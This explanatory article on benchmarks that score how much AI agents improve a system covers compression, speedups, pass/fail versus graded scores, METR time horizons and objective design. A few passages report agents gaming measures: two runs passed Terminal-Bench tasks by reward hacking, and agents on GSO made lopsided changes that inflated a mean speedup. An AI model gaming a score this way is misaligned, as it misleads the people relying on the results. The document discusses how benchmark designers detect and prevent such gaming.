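# Benchmarks that score how much an AI agent improves a system

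## What an improvement-scored task consists of

An improvement-scored task gives an AI agent something that already works and scores the agent on how much it improves a measured quantity, such as the running time of a program or the size of a file. An AI agent here is a language model that can read files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks that researchers use to compare agents. Most agent benchmarks record only whether an attempt succeeded, while improvement-scored benchmarks record the size of the improvement. By late 2026, researchers had built improvement-scored benchmarks for scientific software, graphics-processor code, model compression and the training of AI models.

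Improvement-scored tasks existed before AI agents were tested on them. Since 2006 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter has offered money to anyone who compresses a fixed extract of Wikipedia more tightly than the record holder. The records on the Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, start with a program by Matt Mahoney that compressed 100 MB of text to 18,324,887 bytes. Six months later Alexander Rhatushnyak reached 17,073,018 bytes and won the first award. Mahoney keeps an open ranking of compressors on a similar measure, without prize money. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, ranks entrants on a leaderboard by a metric such as prediction error. Heuristic programming contests, such as those on the Japanese site AtCoder, set problems whose best answer is infeasible to compute and rank programs by how good an answer they find. Builders of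 agent benchmarks borrowed heavily from all of these. MLE-bench grades agents against Kaggle leaderboards, and *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) turned 40 AtCoder contests into tasks for AI systems. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gave human experts and agents the same seven machine-learning problems, each with a starting solution, a machine and a way to score progress.

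### The five parts

The *specification* describes what the system must do, what the agent may change and how the measurement will work. The *starting system* is the program, model or procedure that the agent receives. The *validity gate* is a pass/fail check, usually of correctness, that a submission must clear before anything else about it counts. The *objective* is the quantity the agent has to improve and the direction that counts as improvement, such as lower runtime or higher accuracy. The *budget* is the time, compute, money or number of attempts that the agent may use.

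Let x₀ be the starting system, x the agent's submission, V(x) the gate's verdict (1 for valid, 0 for invalid) and f the objective. If V(x) = 1, the task's result depends on f(x), and comparing f(x) with f(x₀) measures how much the agent improved the system. If V(x) = 0, f(x) is meaningless, because a program can be fast just by skipping the work.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents improve the training algorithms of AI models, gives a similar formal definition. Each task consists of a frozen code repository, a starting model, a final metric, the direction in which that metric should move, and a proxy that takes little compute and that the agent can consult as often as it likes. The agent has four hours on one graphics processor and may change anything except the evaluation, including the training loop, the optimiser and the data pipeline. The proxy is a useful addition to the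 definition because the measure an agent can check while it works may differ from the one that determines its final score.

Two values of the objective serve as points of comparison. The *baseline* is the value for the unimproved system, f(x₀), or, if the designers supply no starting program, for a naive solution. The *reference* is the value for a known good solution, often a human expert's. *RSI-Atlas* (2026), which turns research papers into tasks, lists the starting value, the reference and the gap between them for every task.

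A task needs a baseline, but a reference is optional. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERFRACE, a benchmark of 100 performance tasks from public software projects, none of which requires a known optimisation for comparison. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead builds all but one of its 48 tasks by taking the code behind a published computer-science paper, deleting the paper's own contribution and keeping the deleted code as the reference. Every score can then be compared with a human result, but the tasks are limited to improvements that somebody has already made.

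### A compression task

In a made-up example, an agent must compress a fixed set of files without loss. The starting system is an ordinary compressor that reduces them to 30.0 MB, which is the baseline. An expert's compressor reduces them to 24.0 MB, which is the reference. The agent submits a compressor that reduces them to 22.5 MB. That is 7.5 MB (25%) below the baseline, compared with 6.0 MB (20%) for the expert's.

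The gate checks that unpacking the archive restores every file byte for byte. The objective is a byte count and doesn't measure correctness. If a single byte is wrong, the 22.5 MB result doesn't count, and the agent would have done better to submit the starting compressor unchanged. Neither the gate nor the objective measures whether the code is readable or whether the method would work on other files.

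Even counting bytes takes some care, because an agent could store the contents of the files inside the decompressor and submit an almost empty archive. The Hutter Prize rules block this by adding the size of the software to the size of the archive. The example follows them, so its 22.5 MB includes both the archive and the decompressor. The same rules let contestants tune a compressor to the one file in the contest, even if it fails on every other input. In other settings, such tuning would look like a defect. In the results of *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026), one compressor appears very strong because it was heavily optimised for a single file, and the organisers describe its behaviour as specific to the dataset. Both positions are reasonable, so the specification has to settle which one applies before the agent starts.

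The prize rules also cap each program at 10 GB of memory and, on the current test machine, about 50 hours of running time. These limits belong to the gate because they apply to the submitted program. They are easy to confuse with a budget, which limits whoever writes the program. A contestant may spend years writing a compressor that has to finish in 50 hours.

In a lossless compression task, fidelity is the obvious gate and size is the obvious objective. A lossy compression task can instead use size as the gate and fidelity as the objective, which rewards quite different work. *CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a language model and a storage limit, then compared the compressed models that met the limit by how well they still predicted text. Of 36 submissions, 29 passed verification.

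### A compiler and a library function

Suppose the task is to make a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, produce faster programs. The starting system is the compiler. The gate compiles a collection of test programs and checks that each still behaves correctly. The objective is how long those programs take to run, regardless of how long they take to compile. In *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (2026), agents add missing optimisations to LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, and the evaluation covers whether each patch is correct, beneficial and general. PERFRACE contains a task that looks similar but measures the compiler's own speed. The agent works on a compiler called CCC, and the benchmark times how long CCC takes to compile the database engine SQLite.

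Speeding up a library function is a simpler task. The *speedup* is the old runtime divided by the new one, so if the function takes 80 milliseconds on a fixed set of inputs and the agent's version takes 20, the speedup is 4. The gate checks that the two versions' outputs match, either exactly or within a tolerance where rounding errors are harmless. One task in *RSI-Atlas* is to speed up an operator, a basic computing step, from the image-recognition network Swin. The version by OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra ran 3.09 times as fast as the starting code. The version by Anthropic's Opus 5 fell back to the starting code, so it was no faster. Across the benchmark, 12 of 40 submissions failed to improve on the starting point.

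A speedup also needs a baseline. Tan and colleagues divide the runtime of the unmodified project by that of the submission. *GPUPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics simulations on graphics processors, divides the reference's runtime by the submission's instead. If an expert's version of the function above takes 25 milliseconds and the agent's takes 20, the speedup is 4 by the first rule and 1.25 by the second. Here, "speedup" without qualification means the gain over the starting system.

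### One run from instruction to measurement

The language model inside an agent only produces output, mostly text. The software around it, the *harness*, turns that output into actions by running the model's commands, passing the results back and submitting the work. Benchmark results therefore reflect both the model and the harness, and the harness can matter a good deal. Tan and colleagues gave agents four hours per task under matched budgets. The agents reached an aggregate speedup of 1.44 with a fixed harness and 1.70 when they could revise their own harness during the task.

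*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 32 scientific programs that agents have to make faster. One of the programs is SU2, which simulates the flow of air around a wing section. The agent receives the working program, scripts to build and run it, written instructions and a container with fixed processor and memory limits. It has eight hours and may edit the solver, the shared libraries and the compiler settings.

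The agent looks for slow parts of the program, changes the code, rebuilds it and calls a public test. The test runs the new version on a few inputs, typically two, and reports whether the output is correct and how long the run took, or which step failed. In most tasks it also gives the baseline runtime or the speedup. The agent can repeat this cycle as often as the eight hours allow, but it never sees the checking code. To pass on SU2, a run must complete all 250 iterations of the simulation and write five full snapshots of the air flow, so the agent cannot shorten the runtime by stopping early.

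After the run, a separate verifier rebuilds the submitted files and runs them on private inputs, typically four. For SU2, these include air speeds and wing angles that the agent has not seen. The verifier checks correctness again and times the program repeatedly, excluding setup and compilation. The score uses only these timings and is the share of the baseline runtime that the agent saved, or zero if a check failed.

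Liu and colleagues tested 16 agents on all 32 tasks. Of the 512 results, 472 passed the correctness checks, and 346 of those ran at least 1.25 times as fast as the original program.

Benchmarks differ in which submission they measure. PERFRACE scores the best valid speedup so far, so a bad last edit does not lower the score. FrontierCS 2 requires the agent to name one patch as final and grades only that one, even if an earlier patch scored better during development. Mang and colleagues use this rule because they consider choosing the patch part of a researcher's work. This seems right for a benchmark about research, though a low score can then reflect a poor choice as well as a poor patch.

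### Neighbouring formats

Most readers will have met pass/fail testing. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives an agent a real software bug and runs tests on the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as having become a standard metric in model releases. In the notation above, the result of a pass/fail test is V(x), and there is no f. This suits a bug, which is either gone or not, but it works poorly for compression, where a test that only unpacks the archive would give 29.9 MB and 22.5 MB the same result. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports more than tenfold differences between models that had tied on pass/fail tests.

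Partial credit measures how much of a known job the agent completed, while an improvement score measures how much better the agent made a result that was already complete. The two can look alike because partial credit also produces a number, between 0 and 1. PaperBench, in which agents replicate published AI research, gives partial credit. *AgentTime* (2026) describes its grade as coming from a weighted list of small pass/fail checks, so a score of 0.6 means that the agent passed checks worth 60% of the marks. The designers knew what a finished replication looks like and divided it into checks in advance. A partial-credit version of the compression task might give a fifth of the marks for reading the files, two fifths for writing an archive and two fifths for restoring the originals. The starting compressor would already have full marks.

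Some work has no automatic measure, so people or other AI models have to judge it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark of code quality that maintainers of open-source projects helped build. A solution passes if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would treat as blocking in review. Maintainability arguably matters more than a few percent of runtime, but it can't be measured directly, so the result depends on who wrote the criteria and how the grader applies them.

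Researchers use "open-ended" both for judged work and for improvement-scored tasks, which causes confusion. For improvement-scored tasks, it means that nobody knows the best answer, though answers can still be scored objectively. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of FrontierCS 2, uses problems whose optimum is unknown or out of practical reach but for which a program can check and score any solution. One problem is to pack a set of block shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The evaluator checks that no shapes overlap or stick out, then computes what fraction of the rectangle they fill. In the paper's late-2025 illustration, a human expert filled 87% and OpenAI's GPT-5 filled 47%, so the expert's packing is clearly denser even though the densest possible packing is unknown.

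### A query below one second

A task to bring a four-second database query below one second is not improvement-scored, even though it has a starting system, a gate (the query must return the same rows), a measured quantity and, presumably, a deadline. The result depends only on whether f(x), the query's time in seconds, is less than 1. Final times of 0.99 and 0.05 seconds both succeed, while a query cut from 4 seconds to 1.01 fails despite achieving nearly all of the required reduction.

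The same task would be improvement-scored if it reported the seconds instead. The database and the query would stay the same, and only the target in the agent's instructions would change. Whether a task is improvement-scored therefore depends on its scoring rule, not on whether it measures time. Using several thresholds, such as 2, 1 and 0.5 seconds, would give a crude improvement score.

A task can also have a threshold and still be improvement-scored, as long as something else remains to improve. The first FrontierCS, by Mang and colleagues, includes a problem about searching a million vectors for the nearest match. In one version, the search must stay under a time limit, and the score rises with the share of correct matches. In another, at least 80% of matches must be correct, and the agent tries to cut the search time. Both versions are improvement-scored, although speed is part of the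 gate in the first and the objective in the second.

FrontierCS 2 is harder to classify because it reports both a pass/fail score and an improvement score. In a task about faster video generation, a run passes only if its delay is at most 0.96 times the reference's and several measures of image quality stay close to the reference's values. The main result is the share of runs that pass, which is a pass/fail score by the definition above, although it is based on measurements. FrontierCS 2 also gives each final submission a score from 0 to 100 and reports its margin over the reference, which is an improvement score. Most of the runs that beat the reference on the combined score still counted as failures because they missed a threshold on at least one metric or workload.

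## What a pass/fail verdict records and what it discards

A benchmark can measure a quantity but report only pass or fail, as when a task is to bring a query below one second. Dong and colleagues argue that this practice accounts for much of the saturation in agent benchmarks, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best agents. The usual response is to build a harder version, but they would rather keep the tasks and grade each run by the amount of improvement. They argue that a pass/fail verdict is too coarse and gives no credit beyond the threshold, and that raising the threshold only moves the problem to a different set of agents. The evidence supports them where tasks have a quantity to grade and most agents already pass, which is true of fewer benchmarks than the argument first suggests.

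### One bit per task

Suppose five agents attempt the compression task from the previous section, in which the starting compressor reaches 30.0 MB and the expert's reaches 24.0 MB. All five restore the files correctly, and their archives come to 29.0, 26.0, 23.5, 22.5 and 20.0 MB. If the threshold for passing is 24.0 MB or less, two agents fail and three pass. Of the four gaps between neighbouring results, the verdicts record only the one between 26.0 and 23.5 MB. Moving the threshold could record a different gap, but never more than one.

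Having many tasks lets a benchmark recover some of the ranking that a single pass/fail verdict discards, because different tasks separate different agents. This works only while the agents' results differ, since a task that every agent passes adds the same amount to every score. A verdict carries one bit of information when passing and failing are equally likely, but only about 0.17 bits when 39 runs in 40 pass.

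Pass/fail verdicts barely distinguish the best agents on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software bugs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed its public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only 164 tasks could affect their order. The top two each solved 396 tasks, and their results differed on only 36. The paper also compared adjacent entries using McNemar's test, which checks whether the tasks that only one of two agents solved are split too unevenly to be explained by chance. None of the 29 adjacent pairs in the top thirty differed significantly. On a larger version of the benchmark, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, 14 of 23 adjacent pairs did. Pass/fail verdicts are therefore enough to tell agents apart when there are many tasks and the agents differ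 widely.

Some verdicts are also wrong. Dong and colleagues report that strengthened tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing repairs on SWE-bench Verified, where neighbours on the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart. Correcting the verdicts reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that were not tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. Bug repairs have no measurable quantity to grade, so the remedies are better tests, more tasks or trials, and a ranking that allows ties.

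Failures can differ as much as passes do. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of research tasks, runs that scored 0 had still passed between 52% and 66% of their test cases on average. Failed runs by Claude Opus 4.7 were near the top of that range and those by Kimi K2.6 near the bottom. The tasks in *AI4AI-Bench* could also be used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores of its own attempts, but on most of them, the majority of submissions do not beat the baseline. A pass/fail reward would give all of these submissions zero, so the model could not learn which ones came close.

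### Tiers

To test whether grading restores a lost ranking, Dong and colleagues count how many tiers of ability a benchmark can distinguish. A tier is a group of agents whose score differences could be due to chance. They start with the highest-scoring agent and work down the ranking. Each agent joins the current tier unless it scores significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new one. They judge significance by shuffling the agents' names within each task many times and measuring how large the gaps become by luck alone. This keeps the chance of any false split at about 5%.

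Suppose five agents score 80, 77, 75, 73 and 70, and a gap has to exceed 6 points to be significant. The agents at 80, 77 and 75 form one tier. The agent at 73 is 7 points below the leader, so it falls into a second tier with the agent at 70. This puts the agents at 75 and 73 in different tiers, although the 2-point gap between them is not significant. The number of tiers depends on the rule used to separate them. Liu and colleagues divided their top thirty into three tiers, or into two after correcting for the number of comparisons. A change from one tier to three is informative, but a change from three to four may not be.

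### The same runs scored three ways

Five of the eight benchmarks that Dong and colleagues studied release a continuous result for each run. Two are ALE-Bench and MLE-bench, the contest-based benchmarks from the previous section. In SWE-fficiency, agents try to speed up real software projects, and in AlgoTune they try to speed up numerical programs. The fifth is the task suite of METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete.

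Dong and colleagues scored the released runs in three ways. The first was a pass/fail verdict. They used the official verdict where one existed; otherwise, a run passed if it reached the reference, or beat it by 10% on AlgoTune. The second was a capped score, which gave partial credit up to the reference and no extra credit beyond it. The third was a clipped score, which was 0 at the baseline, 1 at the reference and at most 3, with a logarithmic scale for quantities such as runtime.

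| Benchmark | Reference | Runs that beat it | Tiers in top ten: pass/fail | Capped | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | median human contestant | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune | reference solver | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (seven models) | expert's speedup | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | gold medal | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks | human professional | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | not available |

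ALE-Bench is the clearest example of what a pass/fail verdict discards. Its official score, which Imajuku and colleagues call performance, works like a chess rating. It usually runs from 0 to 3,500 and depends on where a submission would have placed among the human contestants. This score separates the top ten models into three tiers. A pass/fail bar at the median human puts all ten in one tier, and five models pass 39 of the 40 problems. Adding partial credit below the bar still leaves one tier. When Dong and colleagues kept the pass/fail verdict below the bar and added credit only above it, all three tiers returned. The verdict had therefore discarded differences among the runs above the bar, which were nearly half of the total.

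The other benchmarks give the argument less support. On MLE-bench, medals separate the top ten into four tiers, and crediting the margin above gold reduces that to three. Few runs beat gold, and Kaggle metrics have long tails, so a few extreme values add more noise than information. On METR's tasks, there was hardly any margin to credit. METR had also released its scores already capped at the reference, so the clipped score could not be tested. On AlgoTune, crediting the margin adds a tier, but by a separate index the top five models are barely further apart than before.

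Most runs on SWE-fficiency fell below the reference, and giving them partial credit produced the finest ranking in the table. The benchmark's official score is also continuous, but it puts all seven models in a single tier because it combines tasks with a harmonic mean, which lets failed tasks dominate. Replacing a pass/fail verdict with a continuous score can therefore make a ranking worse.

A pass/fail verdict seems to hide the most differences between runs on whichever side of the threshold most runs land. When a benchmark is new and hard, most runs usually fail, and partial credit helps tell them apart. After a few generations of models, most runs pass, and only credit for exceeding the reference helps.

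### Raising the bar

If agents cluster above the bar, the obvious response is to raise it. Researchers can test this directly on ALE-Bench because they can apply any bar to its contest scores afterward. When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, the best model in a one-shot test averaged 1,044 points and human contestants averaged 1,260, so the median human was a demanding standard. Dong and colleagues split the models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later, then tried bars of different heights on both groups.

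A passing bar set at the contest winner's level splits the later top ten into two tiers, but it also gives 89% of the earlier models zero on every task, so it cannot distinguish them. A bar tuned to separate the earlier top ten finds two tiers among them and only one among the later models. Setting a separate bar for each task, at the point where half of the earlier models pass, also leaves the later top ten tied. With six bars per task, the later top ten split into three tiers, as they do under the clipped score. Having several levels of credit on each task helps separate the models, and a continuous score is the extreme case.

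For the earlier models, the tuned bar did about as well as the clipped score, since both separated them into two tiers. A well-placed bar can distinguish between models at first and then lose that ability as the models improve.

This is good evidence against raising the bar on an unchanged set of tasks, but weaker evidence against harder benchmarks, because a new version also brings new tasks, which the test did not simulate. The result is based on 40 problems, and Dong and colleagues had to reconstruct the release dates of 63 of the 95 later models. Among the 32 models whose dates they could verify, the clipped score still gave three tiers and the median-human bar still gave one.

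Ties at the top also matter less to someone comparing the whole field. Among the later models, agreement with the human contest rating is 0.91 for the median-human verdict and 0.94 for the clipped score, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the difference could be chance. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, includes a similar check on 1,463 runs by 19 combinations of model and harness. Moving the pass mark anywhere between 75% and 90% barely changed the ranking, which kept a correlation of at least 0.94 with the ranking at the usual 85%. At 95%, which only about 7% of runs passed, the correlation fell to 0.87. But at the usual mark the two leading combinations had the same pass rate, 54.55%, so the verdicts could not identify the better one.

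### Terminal-Bench with the measurements left in

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out through a computer's command line. One involves a slow database query like the one in the previous section. The test measures the query's runtime, compares it with a threshold and then discards the measurement.

Dong and colleagues changed the tests for 13 such tasks to also print the measured quantity, which took one or two lines of code per task. They then ran four models three times on each task. The 156 runs cost about $115 in total. The pass/fail results separated OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied.

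The printed quantities showed large differences among the tied models. On a portfolio-optimisation task, all of their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 for Opus 5 and only 1.3, about the level of the reference solution, for the other two. On a task about recovering a neural network, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across the experiment, 69% of passing runs beat the reference solution. Two Codex runs had passed by reward hacking, meaning they raised the measured score in a way the designers would not accept. Both stood out once the quantity was visible.

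With three runs per task, the experiment shows convincingly that equal verdicts can hide large differences on a particular task, but it leaves open whether those differences add up to a reliable overall ranking. A statistical test on the quantities separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for pass/fail. The additional pair was Opus 5 and Gemini, and that difference disappeared when the comparison covered only passing runs.

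The remedy also applies to few tasks, since only 18 of the 89 compare a quantity with a threshold and most of the others have nothing to print. According to the data company Snorkel AI, tasks with arbitrary thresholds had already been removed from this version. Dong and colleagues found no threshold tasks in samples of 20 to 30 from each of three other agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, though with samples that small the true share could be as high as 10% to 15%. A verdict also omits the cost of a run, which differed severalfold between tied agents, but cost is a separate measurement from quality.

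### When the decision is binary

A larger margin often isn't worth having, though the discussion so far has assumed that it is. If a machine's controller has to respond within 10 milliseconds, a response in 2 milliseconds may be of no extra use, and a model meant for a phone either fits in the phone's memory or doesn't. In these cases the value of the work jumps at a threshold and stays flat afterwards, so a graded score would rank agents by a difference that nobody needs. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks, but it also points out that when a valid benchmark saturates, the task can count as solved. A tie among the leaders is then the right result.

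When someone proposes a change to a software project, the maintainer either merges it or doesn't. Cognition modeled the verdict of FrontierCode, its code-quality benchmark, on this choice. The grading combines the maintainers' criteria with hidden tests, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes to code from SWE-bench Verified without telling them who had written each one. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They rated these as about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, but approved only 68% of them.

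That last result supports arguments for both pass/fail verdicts and progress ratings. A change that is 90% of the way to mergeable is not worth 90% of a merge, so an average of progress ratings would overstate how much finished work a project receives. But all of these changes had once been merged, so a verdict that goes against a third of them is a noisy measurement, and the ratings held information that the yes-or-no answers lost. METR repeated its analysis, counting any change rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable as a pass, and again found scores of roughly half those from the automatic tests, so the exact threshold mattered little for the question it was asking.

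A pass rate also favors agents that finish jobs. In *EverydayBench*, Qwen Code running GPT-6 Sol ranked seventeenth by mean score but eighth by pass rate, because it completed more jobs than its average would suggest. Someone who wants to hand over whole jobs should probably prefer the pass-rate ranking, while someone who plans to repair the agent's unfinished work might prefer the mean-score ranking.

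Pass rates are also easy to understand. Readers know what "It solved 60% of the tasks" counts, whereas a mean clipped score of 1.4 needs a paragraph explaining baselines and references. This simplicity can mislead, because a 60% score on a benchmark does not mean that maintainers would accept 60% of the agent's work, as METR's study shows.

Verdicts also have a statistical advantage, because they automatically limit each task to one vote. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares SWE-fficiency with GSO, another benchmark for speeding up code, which gives each task a single pass/fail vote. Under SWE-fficiency's continuous score, an agent's ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. Limiting how much any one task could lower the score changed the rank of six of the eight submissions. A better-designed continuous score can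 also limit each task's influence.

### Ability in human working time

METR has the most developed reason for turning quantities into verdicts, which is that it wants to express an agent's ability as a length of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. A task takes a definite amount of human time only if it has a definite end, and "make this program faster" has none. METR therefore set a target of a 30-fold improvement for one of its tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, and lists it as eight hours of work.

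Kwa and colleagues set the thresholds in two ways. For most continuously scored tasks, human professionals worked towards a target score that the agent must also reach. For the RE-Bench tasks, human experts instead did as well as they could in eight hours. The threshold for these tasks is the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours, and METR counts each task as eight hours long.

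METR then fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's time horizon, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For an agent with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1, the chance is one third on a two-hour task and one fifth on a four-hour task.

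Kwa and colleagues also tried keeping the scores continuous. This raised the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to nearly two hours, compared with 56 minutes in METR's standard estimate. They concluded that continuous scoring captures more from the RE-Bench tasks but overstates recent models' horizons. An agent that always gets half of the available score but never matches a human averages 0.5, which continuous scoring treats the same as matching humans half the time. The pass/fail verdict is therefore better evidence for claims about replacing human work.

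The method suits METR's purpose because its tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task has only one pass mark, but the marks vary in difficulty across the suite, which lets METR compare models whose horizons run from two seconds for GPT-2 to almost two hours for OpenAI's o3. The method was never meant to separate models of similar ability. One of its main authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He sees little sense in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best, and thinks the data instead support the long-run trend.

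The method becomes less reliable when models pass the longest tasks. METR (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 passed four RE-Bench tasks in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs, and that its successor, Opus 4.6, passed them in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Pass/fail verdicts on these tasks could then capture almost no further improvement, although each task has a score that could keep rising. A few tasks can also change the headline figure substantially. Removing the publicly available tasks, including RE-Bench, cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

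METR has responded by adding longer tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* raised the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This extends the method soundly and avoids the problem with raising the pass threshold on old tasks, but it is expensive. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the others. Giving credit for results above the threshold would need no new tasks, but METR would have to say how many human hours a result twice as good as the expert's is worth, and nobody has timed people producing one.

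To average graded scores across tasks, designers have to decide how much a doubling of speed on one task is worth against a 5% smaller file on another, and the ranking depends on their answer. A pass/fail verdict avoids most of this problem by counting every pass equally, but it doesn't record how large each improvement was. Dong and colleagues propose reporting the share of runs that pass a strict validity gate, followed by the average graded score.

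Raw measurements such as runtimes can be converted into pass/fail verdicts later, but they can't be recovered from the verdicts. However, a verdict based on a pass mark chosen later is weaker evidence, because whoever sets the mark can see which agents it favours. *AgentTime* draws on 18 agent benchmarks and applies the published pass marks of the 11 that have one. It sets none for the other seven because any mark chosen now would come after the grades were known.

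## Choosing an objective that leaves room to improve

A raw measurement is worth keeping only if agents can still improve it and someone would benefit if they did. Designers of improvement-scored tasks want an objective that a computer can calculate often and with little computing power, and that includes every drawback that matters. A better value should always mean a better system. The best possible value should be unknown, or at least far from the best anyone has reached. Few objectives fully meet all these conditions.

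### Cheap measurements that point the right way

An agent improves a system by trying changes and measuring the results, so the time each measurement takes limits how much it can learn. In eight hours, an agent can make at most 96 five-minute measurements, and it can't finish even one that takes a day. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (2026) deals with this problem in the design of prefetchers, the parts of a processor that guess which data a program will need next. A full evaluation of one design takes over a day, so the agents screen their ideas with quick tests that they write themselves. The system later records how well each quick test agreed with the full evaluation. Without that record, an agent could spend most of its time tuning a design to a test that doesn't predict the full result well.

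Ensuring that a better score reflects a real improvement is harder than it looks, even for speed. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a code-speed benchmark, times each submission on several tests. Suppose a submission runs one test 1,000 times as fast as before and another at a tenth of its old speed. The geometric mean of the two speedups is 10, which suggests a large improvement. The harmonic mean is 2/(0.001 + 10), or about 0.2. If both tests used to take equally long, 0.2 is also the speedup for their total runtime, so running both now takes five times as long. Shetty and colleagues found agents making lopsided changes like this and chose the harmonic mean. The harmonic mean causes problems when it combines whole tasks, as it does on SWE-fficiency, but it seems the better choice for tests of the same program.

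### The size of the decompressor

The Hutter Prize rules count the size of the decompressor and the archive, plus the length of any command-line options. They forbid programs to read from the network or from outside dictionaries. Mahoney's ranking, the Large Text Compression Benchmark, also counts dictionaries, configuration files and anything else the decompressor needs.

In the prize's records, the archive shrank by 1,391,157 bytes between Mahoney's starting entry and Rhatushnyak's first winning one. But the decompressor grew from 35,328 to 174,616 bytes, which offset a tenth of that reduction. An objective that counted only the archive would have overstated the improvement.

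Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* gives the theory behind the rule. Let X be the data and M a model that assigns a probability to every possible file. With M, a compressor can store X in log(1/P(X|M)) bits, so a model that predicts the file well produces a small archive. The decompressor has to contain M too, which takes L(M) bits. The quantity to minimise is the sum,

L(M) + log(1/P(X|M)).

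Suppose one model takes up 5 MB and produces a 20 MB archive, while another takes up 1 MB and produces a 22 MB archive. The second has the smaller total, 23 MB against 25 MB, even though its archive is larger. A large language model would probably predict Wikipedia better than either, but its weights could easily take up more space than the text.

The decompressor's size should count in full if it will unpack only one fixed file. If it will unpack a million files, its size hardly matters, and the prize's rule would penalise a compressor that most people would want. In general, the score should count the resources that the user of the result will need.

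The sizes of the archive and decompressor are easy to add because both are measured in bytes. Memory and running time have no common unit with file size, so the prize caps them instead. Mang and colleagues also set time and memory limits in FrontierCS. A program that exceeds either limit scores zero, and on most of the contest-style problems a faster program does not score higher. They want a higher score to reflect a better strategy rather than more computation. Benchmarks of software speed often leave more out. Zhi Chen and colleagues point out in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* that a change that improves one resource can worsen another, such as memory use, or raise the risk of breaking something.

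### Problems with no known best answer

One source of suitable tasks is the large family of combinatorial problems, in which a program has to choose among far more arrangements than it could ever try. FrontierCS draws on these, and Mang and colleagues set three formal conditions for a problem:

- Nobody knows how to compute the best answer for all instances in practical time.
- A program can check any answer and give it a numerical score for quality.
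- A generator can produce many new instances of varying difficulty.

The block-packing problem described earlier meets all three. A human expert filled 87% of the rectangle, while GPT-5 filled 47% in late 2025. Changing the number of blocks creates a new instance with its own unknown optimum, so an agent can't succeed by remembering an old answer.

Most programming-contest problems fail the first condition because they have a single correct answer. Mang and colleagues therefore had experts at the level of the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, propose ways to open them up, for example by asking for the smallest valid structure the program can find. Each new problem then got a checker, test data and a reference solution, and another expert reviewed the result. This produced 107 of the benchmark's original 156 problems, and the other 49 came from doctoral students'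 unsolved research questions. The benchmark had grown to 240 problems by the 2026 conference version.

Even when nobody can solve a problem exactly, heuristics may already come within a fraction of a percent of the optimum. The FrontierCS reviewers had to reject problems for which a nearly optimal solution left little room for improvement, which is a sensible addition to the formal conditions.

The designers also had to confirm that the human reference was much stronger than the best model's answer. This ensures that models have room to improve, but it complicates the paper's main finding that models remain far behind human experts, because the designers selected the contest problems for that gap. The finding is more informative about how long the gap lasts as new models appear than about how large it was at the start.

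### Optimisations from a project's history

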